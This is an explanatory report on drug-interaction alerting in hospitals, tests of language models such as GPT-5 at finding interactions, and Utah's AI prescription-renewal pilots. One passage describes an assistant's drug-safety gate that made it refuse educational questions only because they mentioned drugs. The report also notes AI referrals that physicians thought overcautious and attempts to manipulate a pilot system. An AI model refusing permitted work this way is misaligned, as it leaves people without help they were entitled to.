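The Dutch units used a short list of high-priority drug pairs. A short list is the simplest way to reduce false alarms, but pairs left off it trigger no alert. Fung and colleagues suggest that the US government's list is too short, because it omits some pairs that all three commercial databases treat as contraindicated.

A hospital can also write its own list. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes one that pharmacists built from medication errors recorded between 2011 and 2013. The first version covered 150 drugs. Such a list fits the mistakes the hospital's doctors make, but it won't include a rare combination that nobody there has prescribed yet, or one that harmed a patient without anyone noticing the cause.

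Hospitals can keep more of the coverage by using severity tiers, which interrupt doctors for the worst interactions, show moderate ones at the side of the screen and hide the rest. But which alerts interrupt doctors then depends on the publisher's grades. Of the anticoagulant pairs above, a hospital that interrupted doctors only for "major" interactions would do so for 65 with Micromedex and 17 with Lexicomp. Some hospitals regrade individual pairs, which takes pharmacists' time and creates a local version that someone has to maintain.

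Rules that use patient data are meant to make each alert more accurate instead of shortening the list. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so a dose that is safe for most people can build up in a patient whose kidneys work poorly. A rule that checks the latest kidney test can issue an alert only for such patients. This reduces false alarms and catches errors that a table of drug pairs could not include.

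Some drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm by lengthening the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes an alert that appears only if an earlier recording showed a corrected QT interval of at least 500 milliseconds. The alert does not appear for most patients who need one of these drugs, but it also does not appear for a patient with a dangerous interval who has never had an electrocardiogram at a hospital that shares the records.

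Missing data is the main weakness of such rules. If there is no kidney test on file, the rule must either treat the kidneys as healthy and risk a miss, or warn anyway and risk a false alarm. Co and colleagues note that most hospitals have trouble keeping pregnancy status accurate in the record, so alerts about drugs that harm a fetus often fail to appear even though the database contains them. This is probably one reason the advanced checks do so badly on the Leapfrog test.

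### When an alert stops working

Publishers revise the pairs and grades in their databases, but hospitals manage their own drug codes and any rules their staff have written. Researchers seem to have published little about how fast publishers add new drugs or remove outdated warnings, but they have documented many cases in which a change to the drug list never reached a rule that depended on it.

Wright, Ai and colleagues collected 68 alert failures from 14 US sites for *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. Ten happened because someone introduced a new code or term without updating the rules. At one medical center, a rule reminded doctors to test the blood of patients on carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. When a new brand called Equetro came out, staff added it to the ordering menu but not to the rule, so doctors got no reminders for patients on Equetro.

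Automatic updates can cause the opposite problem. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an alert for smokers who were not receiving any drug to help them quit, such as varenicline tablets. In 2021, US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the software added it to the list of quitting aids. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray.

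*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a longer failure at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Amiodarone, a heart drug, can damage the thyroid, and an alert told doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken it for a year without a recent test. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, but the rule would not have applied to them until they had taken the drug for a year, so the number of alerts fell too slowly for anyone to notice. In February 2013, one of the researchers tried to demonstrate the alert, and it did not appear. By then the system had missed an estimated 9,774 alerts, though one patient can account for several.

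The researchers then plotted daily counts for all 201 active alerts and found a worse case. Someone had apparently edited a rule about lead tests for two-year-olds by mistake, adding conditions for sex and smoking status but leaving the required values blank. The rule's conditions could never be met, so the system missed about 177,000 alerts over 850 days. The hospital's change log had no record of the edit, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

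Staff notice excess alerts much sooner than missing ones. When a drug classification service at the same hospital failed, the system began telling doctors to prescribe aspirin or a similar drug to heart patients who were already taking one, and complaints arrived almost immediately. Users reported 37 of the 68 failures in the later collection, and they were much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one.

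Counting alerts each day catches sudden failures. One hospital's automated monitoring detected that an alert about medical scans had dropped from more than 1,000 appearances a day to none, although no doctor had complained in four days. Such monitoring would probably not have caught the amiodarone failure early, because that alert declined so gradually. A hospital could also keep a fictitious patient on file who should trigger the alert. But a test patient created before November 2009 would have kept the old drug code, and the alert would still have worked for that patient. Staff would have needed to enter a new test patient after every change.

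## Language models compared with drug-interaction databases

A language model reads drug names as text, so a changed drug code would not have stopped it from warning about amiodarone. It can also read details about the patient that a table of drug pairs leaves out. But to replace an interaction checker, it would have to find most dangerous combinations without warning about many harmless ones, and most studies have measured only how many dangerous ones it finds.

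Early results varied widely. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* (Ong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 30 studies of AI and harm from medicines, published up to October 2024. In one, four chatbots were between 47% and 79% accurate when researchers checked them against Micromedex. In another, ChatGPT identified 39 of 40 interacting drug pairs. None of the 30 studies tested a model prospectively, on patients still being treated.

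### GPT-5 in intensive care

In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the drug lists of 101 intensive care patients at a hospital in Bursa, Turkey. The lists all came from one day in September 2025 and had eight drugs on average. The researchers told the model that it was a clinical pharmacologist and asked it to report only major (grade D) and contraindicated (grade X) interactions. The prompt did not include doses, test results or other illnesses.

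The answer key was the interaction checker in UpToDate, a commercial reference for doctors. No expert judged the individual alerts. GPT-5 raised 726 alerts, and the table shows how UpToDate rates the same drug pairs.

| UpToDate's grade | GPT-5 alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| X (avoid the combination) | 21 | 3% |
| D (consider changing treatment) | 59 | 8% |
| C (monitor the patient) | 262 | 36% |
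| B (no action needed) | 35 | 5% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

Only 80 alerts, or 11%, concerned pairs that UpToDate grades D or X. For the 262 grade C pairs, GPT-5 had found a listed interaction but overrated it. Some of the 349 unlisted pairs may not reflect real disagreements either. The researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three drugs for high blood pressure, as interactions, but the prompt didn't include this exception.

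GPT-5 also missed 25 pairs that UpToDate grades D. It therefore caught 59 of 84, or 70%.

The low share of correct alerts comes partly from the number of drug pairs. A patient on eight drugs has 28 pairs, and the reported mean and spread of drug counts imply roughly 3,350 pairs across the 101 patients. GPT-5 raised no alert for about 80% of the pairs that UpToDate does not grade D or X. But only about 3% of all pairs had those grades, so false alarms far outnumbered correct alerts.

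### What the headline figures measure

Ceylan and colleagues report a sensitivity of 69.8%, a specificity of 52.4% and a positive predictive value of 81.5% for GPT-5. They excluded 17 patients for whom UpToDate listed no D or X interaction, then compared one overall grade from each system for each of the other 84 patients, treating D as positive and X as negative. "Specificity" here is the share of patients with a contraindicated (X) combination whom GPT-5 also graded X. The three figures therefore don't measure how well GPT-5 detects serious interactions, although a reader would probably assume they do.

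The figures are also in the wrong places. UpToDate graded 54 patients D, and GPT-5 agreed on 44 of them. With UpToDate as the reference, the sensitivity is

$$\frac{44}{54} = 81.5\%.$$

The published specificity of 69.8% is actually the positive predictive value, because it divides 44 by 63, the number of patients whom GPT-5 graded D. The correct specificity is 11 out of 30, or 36.7%. GPT-5 gave the other 19 patients with a contraindicated combination the milder grade. The error does not affect the overall agreement of 65.5%, but that figure falls to 54.5% if the 17 excluded patients count as disagreements.

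GPT-5 raised at least one alert for each of the 101 patients, including those 17. It therefore had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero for identifying patients with a serious interaction. A doctor could not have used it to decide whose prescriptions to review first.

Ceylan and colleagues also report two figures that contradict each other. They give a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which would require at least 51 of the 101 patients to have none, but they also say that 84 patients had at least one. The reported average of 1.1 interactions and standard deviation of 1.8 fit a median of zero better, so the mistake may be in the patient-level comparison.

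### GPT-5 on shorter lists

GPT-5 looks much better in *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* (Lee, Simon and colleagues, 2026), which used 40 invented surgery patients, most of them taking only two or three drugs. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, wrote the cases, and an anesthesiologist checked them. The prompt gave the patient's age, drugs and operation, and asked for relevant interactions and advice on managing them. Lexicomp supplied the reference answers. Over two runs, the free version of GPT-5 answered correctly 76 out of 80 times (95%).

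However, every case contained an interaction and extra warnings did not lower the score, so the test favored long lists of warnings, as LabSafety Bench did. The result is compatible with the very large number of alerts in Bursa.

A third test of GPT-5 did count false alarms. Ceylan and colleagues report that Tayeb and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a panel of experienced oral surgeons on 500 standardized oral surgery cases. GPT-5 caught 98.0% of the serious interactions, but its specificity was 56.7%. If one patient in ten had a serious interaction, about one in five of its flags would be correct.

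Older models sometimes had the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues cite a study of hospital patients in which GPT-3.5 had a sensitivity of 6% to 16% and a specificity above 95%. Newer models may miss fewer interactions but warn too often, although the studies' prompts and patients differ too much to be sure. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models may have a better balance.

### Tests with one right answer

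Many researchers avoid extra warnings by asking for a single answer. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, wrote 750 scenarios for three older models: GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B. They took the correct grades from the drug database LexiDrug, and three pharmacists reviewed every case.

In one task, the models had to pick which of two candidate drugs interacted with a given drug. They were right 82% to 87% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. In another, they had to find the one interacting pair among four to six drugs, and their accuracy was 69% to 80%. The models missed 20% to 26% even of the combinations that patients should avoid altogether, including enoxaparin with alteplase, which can cause serious bleeding.

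In the remaining task, the models judged whether a proposed grade for a drug pair was correct. Half the proposed grades were wrong, so guessing would again score 50%. The models scored 50% to 61%. The task tests grading more than detection, because a model could detect an interaction and still assign the wrong grade, such as "monitor" instead of "consider changing treatment". Blotske and colleagues asked each question nine times, and the models judged only 31% to 43% of the proposed grades correctly in all nine runs.

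*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, on 2,443 simulated consultations. Each model was instructed to act as a doctor in a particular department, read a conversation with a patient, and choose one of three drugs. One drug was irrelevant to the patient's complaint, one would treat it but was dangerous for this patient, and one was both suitable and safe. In 1,380 cases the danger was an interaction, and in 1,063 it was a contraindication, such as an illness that makes the drug unsuitable.

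DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 59% on contraindications and 38% on interactions. The eight models averaged 44% and 28%. Random guessing would score 33%, and seven of the models scored below that on interactions, probably because they often chose the dangerous drug when it suited the symptoms. Zhao and colleagues write that models had more trouble when the conversation implied a risk instead of stating it. For example, a patient might mention having regular blood tests since a heart valve operation instead of saying "I take warfarin". The paper doesn't report separate scores for stated and implied risks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

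Errors in the answer key may also explain some of the low scores. A program built the key from a drug database and marked a drug as safe whenever its entry did not list the relevant interaction or contraindication. GPT-4 then screened the cases for realism and correctness, but Zhao and colleagues describe no review by doctors or pharmacists.

### Reviewing whole prescriptions

A pharmacist reviewing a prescription doesn't know in advance whether it contains an interaction, a wrong dose or no problem. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested models on a task closer to this one. It used 100 prescriptions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists, in which the competition's experts had identified 270 problems, including 33 interactions. The prompt gave each model the role of a clinical pharmacist and instructed it to list every problem,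 with reasons. Two pharmacists compared the responses with the experts' answers.

| Model | Interactions found, out of 33 | All problems found, out of 270 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24 (73%) | 153 (57%) |
| Kimi K2 | 20 (61%) | 190 (70%) |
| DeepSeek | 13 (39%) | 175 (65%) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 10 (30%) | 141 (52%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 (30%) | 122 (45%) |

Qwen did best on interactions but ranked third overall, so overall rank is a poor guide to which model would best check interactions. The test included only 33 interactions, so Qwen's lead over Kimi could be due to chance. All five models could search the internet, yet three still missed most of the interactions. Huang and colleagues say that professional review software performs above 95%, but that figure comes from other work, and they did not run the software on the same prescriptions. They also left the models' extra warnings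 out of the score.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the records of 277 real patients in north-west England. The model had no access to any drug database. Its long prompt asked for a full medication review, described what counts as a useful intervention and warned against being overcautious. One experienced clinician judged the model's output for each patient.

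The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, and 12 of the 71 who didn't, which gives a specificity of 83%. But it got everything right, including what to do, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Only 25 of its 178 failures were factual errors, and the other 153 came from misjudging the patient's situation or how British healthcare works.

One patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping one, even though the prompt included an explanation that doctors often combine tablets to reach a dose. For another patient, the model correctly identified an interaction between methotrexate and a painkiller, then advised withholding the methotrexate without consulting the specialist who manages it. Withholding it could have brought back a serious disease. This answer would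 have passed most of the interaction tests above, because they only score whether the model found the pair.

Normand and colleagues also checked fixed prescribing rules, such as one that flags anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients with a stomach ulcer. They wrote ten rules as database queries, with help from an AI coding tool, and dropped two because of programming errors. The clinician agreed that 51 of 73 patients (70%) flagged by the other eight rules needed a change for the reason given. The clinician agreed in 15 of 15 cases for two rules about clearly dangerous combinations, but in only 5 of 10 for a rule about missing liver tests.

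When the clinician agreed with a rule, the model always flagged the patient, but it identified the specific problem the rule had flagged only 83% of the time. An operator who replaced these rules with the model would therefore miss some problems that the rules catch every time.

### When the database is the answer key

Blotske and colleagues write that rule-based software has "100% performance" at finding drug interactions. The correct answers in their test came from a drug-interaction database, so the database scores 100% by definition, and a language model can match that score but not exceed it.

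Suppose a set of prescriptions contains 100 real interactions, and a database lists 80 of them. A perfect model would flag all 100, but a test that uses the database as its answer key would count 20 of those warnings as false alarms and give the model a positive predictive value of 80%. The database would get a perfect score despite missing 20 interactions.

The same problem affects the 11% from Bursa. Let $A$ be the number of alerts, $L$ the number that match the answer key, and $v$ the share of the remaining alerts that are correct anyway. The true positive predictive value is

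$$\frac{L + v(A-L)}{A}.$$

With $A = 726$ and $L = 80$, the share of alerts that are correct rises from 11% to 33% if a quarter of the extra alerts are correct. About 44% of the extra alerts would have to be correct for the overall share to reach half. That seems unlikely for pairs with no listed interaction, but it is less clear for the 262 grade C pairs, because databases disagree so much about severity. GPT-5 might have done noticeably better against Micromedex, which calls far more pairs "major" than Lexicomp does.

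A database used as an answer key can also make a model look worse by including warnings that don't matter. If GPT-5 rightly ignored a drug pair with such a warning, the test would count that as a miss. The English clinician rejected 30% of the rules' flags, so this may happen fairly often.

Expert panels avoid both errors if they judge every warning on its merits. The oral surgeons came closest, though they used a severity scale based on Lexicomp. The Chinese competition also relied on experts, but its answer key listed only problems, so the key could not show whether an extra warning was correct.

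The experts also shouldn't see the model's answer before giving their own. Normand's clinician did see it, and in 95.7% of cases agreed with the model about whether the patient needed a change. The researchers then ran the model ten more times on each patient. It repeated its original answer 96.4% of the time for patients it had flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for patients it had passed. From this, they estimate that a fresh run would agree with the clinician only 87.8% of the time. The clinician was probably influenced by the model's output, and the specificity of 83% is probably too high.

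Researchers could also test models against records of actual harm. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* used reports of suspected drug reactions and compared the models' choice of the drug most likely to have caused each reaction with the judgment of three experts. This task differs from finding interactions, but researchers could build an interaction test from similar reports. The test would include harmful combinations missing from every database, but only if someone had noticed and reported the injury.

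Ordinary medical records are less useful for telling which patients needed a prescription change. Normand and colleagues checked whether patients' prescriptions changed within three months of a medication review. They changed after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of reviews coded as finding none, so the researchers could not use these codes to identify the patients who had needed a change.

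A fairer comparison would mix the warnings from a model and a database, hide which system produced them, and ask several pharmacists whether each warning should change the patient's treatment. This would still miss interactions that neither system flagged, so the pharmacists would also have to review some prescriptions without seeing the warnings.

### A safety gate on every answer

False alarms do a different kind of harm when a checker can make a chatbot refuse to answer. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a medical assistant built from several language-model steps and tested on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's set of 525 clinical tasks, where a language model grades each answer against written criteria. The assistant includes a drug-safety gate that compares drugs with the patient's condition. The gate's table is small and exists largely as instructions in the prompts. One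 entry says that loperamide, a diarrhea drug, is unsuitable for someone who also has a fever. If the assistant has to translate a leaflet that recommends loperamide to such a patient, the gate makes it refuse or add a warning.

When Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied the gate to every type of task, the assistant's score fell by 13.8 percentage points in a 50-case trial. It began refusing educational questions and requests to counter misinformation just because they mentioned drugs. The developers then limited the gate to documents such as translated prescriptions and discharge instructions. They credit this narrower version with a gain of 2.2 points on the full 525 cases and 5.0 points on the cases designed to provoke unsafe answers.

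The size of the drop is uncertain. A score from 50 cases has a standard error of about seven points, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco warn against trusting such small trials. Another of their rules seemed to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 on all 525. The gain of 2.2 points is no larger than the standard error of a full run. Still, the refusals are a plausible reason for a real drop. A drug's name alone doesn't show whether anyone is going to take it, so the gate had the same difficulty as a chemical checker that flags a warning against mixing bleach and ammonia.

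### Giving the model a database

A model could also look up drug interactions before answering. The review *Immunological Drug–Drug Interactions in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy* reports that DrugGPT, which draws on the DrugBank database and clinical guidelines, outperformed general models on drug-safety tasks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that using DrugGPT is better than looking up a pair of drugs directly in DrugBank.

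Access to sources doesn't prevent every error either. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, the search tool that wrote the surgery cases, recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that did not apply.

A database would fix some mistakes completely. Monomil XL is a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, but in three different cases the English model described it as containing clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid. A lookup would have given the right ingredient each time. But only 14% of that model's failures were factual errors, so even a perfect database would have left most of its failures in place.

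### What models add and what they lose

Models are most useful for information that doesn't fit into a table of drug pairs. In the surgery cases, GPT-5 often mentioned risks that matter more in old age, such as falls and delirium. Lexicomp advises avoiding tramadol with propofol if possible, while GPT-5 suggested careful dosing and monitoring if the patient needed both. A model can also read free text, so a note that a patient "stopped the blood thinner last week" could in principle prevent a false alarm. The English study didn't test this, because its records contained only codes, and the missing context may have caused some of the model's errors.

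An interaction table always returns the same result for the same pair of drugs, but a model may not. Normand and colleagues scored ten runs for each patient on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between a patient's best and worst score averaged 0.55. GPT-5 made four errors in the surgery test, all on cases that it answered correctly in its other run. When Huang and colleagues repeated their test a day later, Kimi's scores were very stable, but Doubao's were less so. A hospital could run a model several times and combine the warnings, but that would cost more and probably raise more false alarms.

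A doctor who doubts a database's warning can usually open the entry and read the evidence behind it. A model's explanation may sound just as convincing when it has no source, as with the three descriptions of Monomil XL. This matters most for combinations that no database lists. Warnings about these could be a model's most useful contribution, but they are also the hardest for a doctor to check. Some of GPT-5's 349 unlisted pairs may be real interactions, but nobody has reviewed them. Pharmacists could review such warnings away from the ward and add the ones they confirm to the hospital's own rules, so that doctors see only those.

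## AI prescribing limited to a fixed list of drugs

A language model that misses some dangerous drug combinations can still be fairly safe if the only drugs it can prescribe rarely do serious harm. Utah has approved two pilots that rely heavily on this idea. In one, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, but only for about 190 common drugs. In the other, which began on October 5, 2026, Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of creams and gels.

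Both companies needed the state's permission because prescribing normally requires a license. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator to waive a rule for one company for up to twelve months, and can extend the agreement twice.

### Which drugs are on the lists

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the full list of 192 drugs, from acetaminophen to vitamin E. The list leaves out controlled substances, such as opioids, because people may misuse them. Doctronic also left out injectable drugs "for safety's sake", its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

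The other two exclusions are short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. The AI looks up what a patient takes in Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that such a record may not show recent blood tests, a new diagnosis or a doctor's note to stop a drug. Warfarin and lithium, which need regular blood tests, are not on the list. But the list does include metformin and five statins, drugs for which test results matter according to the memorandum.

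The state has since removed two drugs from the list. One is flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. The other is butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, which can cause dependence. Both were on the list even though several doctors and pharmacists had reviewed it and recommended deletions before the launch.

The list gives each drug's ingredients and uses, but not its strength, form or maximum duration. It includes ketorolac, a painkiller that patients should not take by mouth for more than five days, although the AI's shortest renewal is for 30 days. It also includes medroxyprogesterone for contraception, a use for which patients normally get the drug by injection. The list alone would not prevent these renewals, but other rules may well do so, since the agreement limits the number of renewals for each drug and the pilot excludes injectables.

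Nolla's list is much narrower. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills or hormones for acne. The most important exclusion is isotretinoin, a very effective acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

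### Fixed checks and the model's judgment

Suppose a woman in Utah asks Doctronic to renew her blood pressure pills. An outside company verifies her identity, and she uploads a photo of the bottle. The AI reads the label and compares the name on it with hers. If the names don't match or the label is illegible, the AI tells her it can't help. The system then checks Surescripts, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a physician.

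Next, the AI asks her what the pills are for, whether they work, what else she takes, and whether she has allergies, side effects or new illnesses. It uses her answers to decide whether clinical guidelines support a renewal. It should send the case to a physician if the answers conflict or suggest a complication. Another language model reviews the conversations for safety.

The drug list, the renewal periods and the ban on changing a dose are fixed rules. The model has to interpret her answers and judge whether the drug still suits her. Doctronic also promises in its proposal to check for interactions, but it doesn't specify whether a database or the model will do this. The difference matters because some drugs on the list are dangerous together. Sildenafil and nitroglycerin, for example, can cause a fatal drop in blood pressure. Ibuprofen and apixaban, an anticoagulant like warfarin, are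 another dangerous pair on the list.

Nolla's system also has fixed rules about the patient. It blocks or refers anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drugs. It does the same if the acne scores above 3.5 on a scale from 0 (clear) to 4 (severe). This last rule is only reliable if the score is accurate. If the AI produces the score and rates severe acne as 3.2, the rule will let the case through.

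### How an allowlist limits the worst outcome

Like the supermarket's list of foods, an allowlist of drugs stops anything that nobody has approved. It also limits how much harm the model's mistakes can do. Let $L$ be the drugs on the list, $E$ the patients whom the rules accept, and $h(d,x)$ the harm that drug $d$ could do to patient $x$. If the rules work, the harm from a wrong prescription is at most

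$$\max_{d \in L,\; x \in E} h(d,x).$$

This limit on harm depends on the most dangerous drug on the list, so adding one risky drug could raise it, but adding 100 vitamins would not. The model's accuracy affects how often patients come to harm, but it doesn't change the limit.

The limit on patients is weaker than the limit on drugs because it often depends on what people say about themselves. If a pregnant woman tells Nolla's AI that she isn't pregnant, the program accepts her even though she is outside $E$. She might get tretinoin cream, which doctors usually advise against in pregnancy, although the skin absorbs little of it. She can't get isotretinoin whatever she says, because it isn't on the list.

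Doctronic's list allows much worse outcomes. A patient on apixaban might not mention that he has started taking ibuprofen every day or noticed blood in his urine. Every fixed check could pass, and the renewal could contribute to a fatal bleed. Refusing to renew apixaban can also be fatal, because stopping it raises the risk of a stroke.

A drug can also be wrong for a patient who tells the truth. Clindamycin gel is unsuitable for people who have had ulcerative colitis, so the AI has to ask about it and act on the answer. The formula covers only harm from the drug itself, but even a harmless cream may delay the right treatment if the spots on someone's face come from a different disease.

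An outdated allowlist blocks new drugs, which is inconvenient but safe. But when researchers discover that a drug on the list is dangerous, the AI can still prescribe it until someone removes it from the list.

### How physician review loosens

In the pilots, physicians first check every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, they later check prescriptions only after the AI has sent them, and finally check only a sample. The table also includes Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs in a similar pilot. Legion Health's figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and Nolla's come from *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

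| | Review before sending | Review after sending | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Sample each week |

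The state describes Nolla's final stage slightly differently, with a monthly sample of at least 10%. It also says that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage. To move on, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of the cases that its fixed rules should stop. A serious injury would return every prescription to advance review.

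Under Doctronic's original terms, the AI could have qualified to renew anticoagulants based on 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure pills. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be

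$$0.999^{250} \approx 0.78.$$

Only patients who should be stopped test Nolla's fixed rules, so the test is smaller than the total number of patients suggests. If 10 of the first 100 patients should have been stopped and the system stopped all 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. The state could learn more by entering fictitious patients who should all be refused, much as the Leapfrog test does in hospitals.

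A small sample is easier to justify for acne creams than for anticoagulants, since most mistakes with a cream cause mild, reversible harm. The state says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months, when physicians still had to authorize every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They agreed with 69% of the referrals and thought the others were overcautious.

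Of every 100 requests, the AI correctly referred about 19 to a physician, unnecessarily referred about 9, and recommended renewal in 6 or 7 where the physician wanted more information. These figures roughly imply a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 69%. A far larger share of its referrals were justified than of the hospital alerts that doctors mostly override, although a physician's request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal was dangerous.

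Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, with at least one of two physicians approving 97% of the recommended renewals. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. This could only raise the approval rate, because the second physician had no chance to object to renewals the first had approved. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with one another.

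All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient left out an illness, the AI and the physician would both have missed it. The state has started an independent review, but an outside reviewer who reads only the same conversations would miss it too.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. An outside security test found potential weaknesses when people deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users and that fixed limits prevent the AI from supplying controlled substances. The second conclusion is stronger because, if a separate program enforces the list, someone who tricks the model still can't get an opioid, though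 they might get a listed drug that is wrong for them.

### Objections from physicians and pharmacists

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had started, and in April called on the state to suspend it immediately. In its letter, the board argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, because patients may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still checking every renewal and that the AI couldn't start or change a treatment. This answers the board's objection for the first stage of the pilot but not for the later ones, in which the AI sends renewals without waiting for a physician.

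According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, later said that the AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it gets, and that patients may omit things by accident or on purpose. One remedy would be to require access to the patient's full medical record. The state decided only to encourage such access, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It also argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors already renew drugs without seeing the full record. But the state concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most for long-term illnesses, which are what Doctronic treats.

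Members of the pharmacy and medical boards also objected to particular drugs, and the state responded by proposing stricter rules for several of them. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, other drugs and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if the patient answered "yes" to any question. Patients would also need current test results on file and regular appointments. For chlorthalidone, which can disturb the body's salts, the state proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Requiring a test result is safer than relying on the patient's memory, and the program can refuse to renew the drug if the result is missing. The proposals weaken the state's argument that the list had already excluded the drugs for which medical records matter most.

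The American College of Physicians (2026) argues that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe to work alone. It wants independent evidence on missed problems and wrongful refusals, and it warns that reviewers may come to trust the AI too much. Doctronic's founders reply that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. Running out of medicine harms many people, but the pilot has not yet produced good evidence that it reduces this harm.

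Another worry is that the list will grow. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warns in a commentary described by TechTarget that changes to a system may get less scrutiny than its launch. Pavelle hopes to add some injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. Each addition could increase the most harm the system could do, so each deserves its own review.

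### Amazon Pharmacy's medication directions

Fixed rules can also limit how a model writes a prescription's instructions. Doctors often send directions in shorthand, such as "1 tab po bid", and pharmacy staff turn them into "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice daily". A mistake in the directions can double a dose even when the drug is right. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hybrid system that Amazon Pharmacy tested for this task.

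The system first standardizes the doctor's text. A small language model picks out the parts of the instruction, such as the dose, route and frequency, and ordinary code uses pharmacy rules to assemble them into a sentence. If an essential part is missing or the parts conflict, the system withholds its suggestion and a person writes the directions. Because the model doesn't write the final sentence, it has fewer ways to add something the doctor didn't order.

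Pais and colleagues trained the small model on about 1,000 directions that experts had labeled. They then compared the whole system with two others on 1,200 prescriptions, counting near misses, which are errors that staff catch before the medicine reaches the patient. A model trained on 1.5 million past directions produced 1.51 times as many near misses as their system, and a larger general-purpose model produced 4.38 times as many. General-purpose models have improved a lot since then, so their gap would probably be smaller now.

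When Amazon used the system in its working pharmacy, near misses fell by 33%, but near misses include only the errors that someone notices. If staff trusted the suggestions and checked them less carefully, near misses would also fall, but more errors would reach patients. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because experts reviewed the directions in the comparison on 1,200 prescriptions.

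## Security checks on code written by AI

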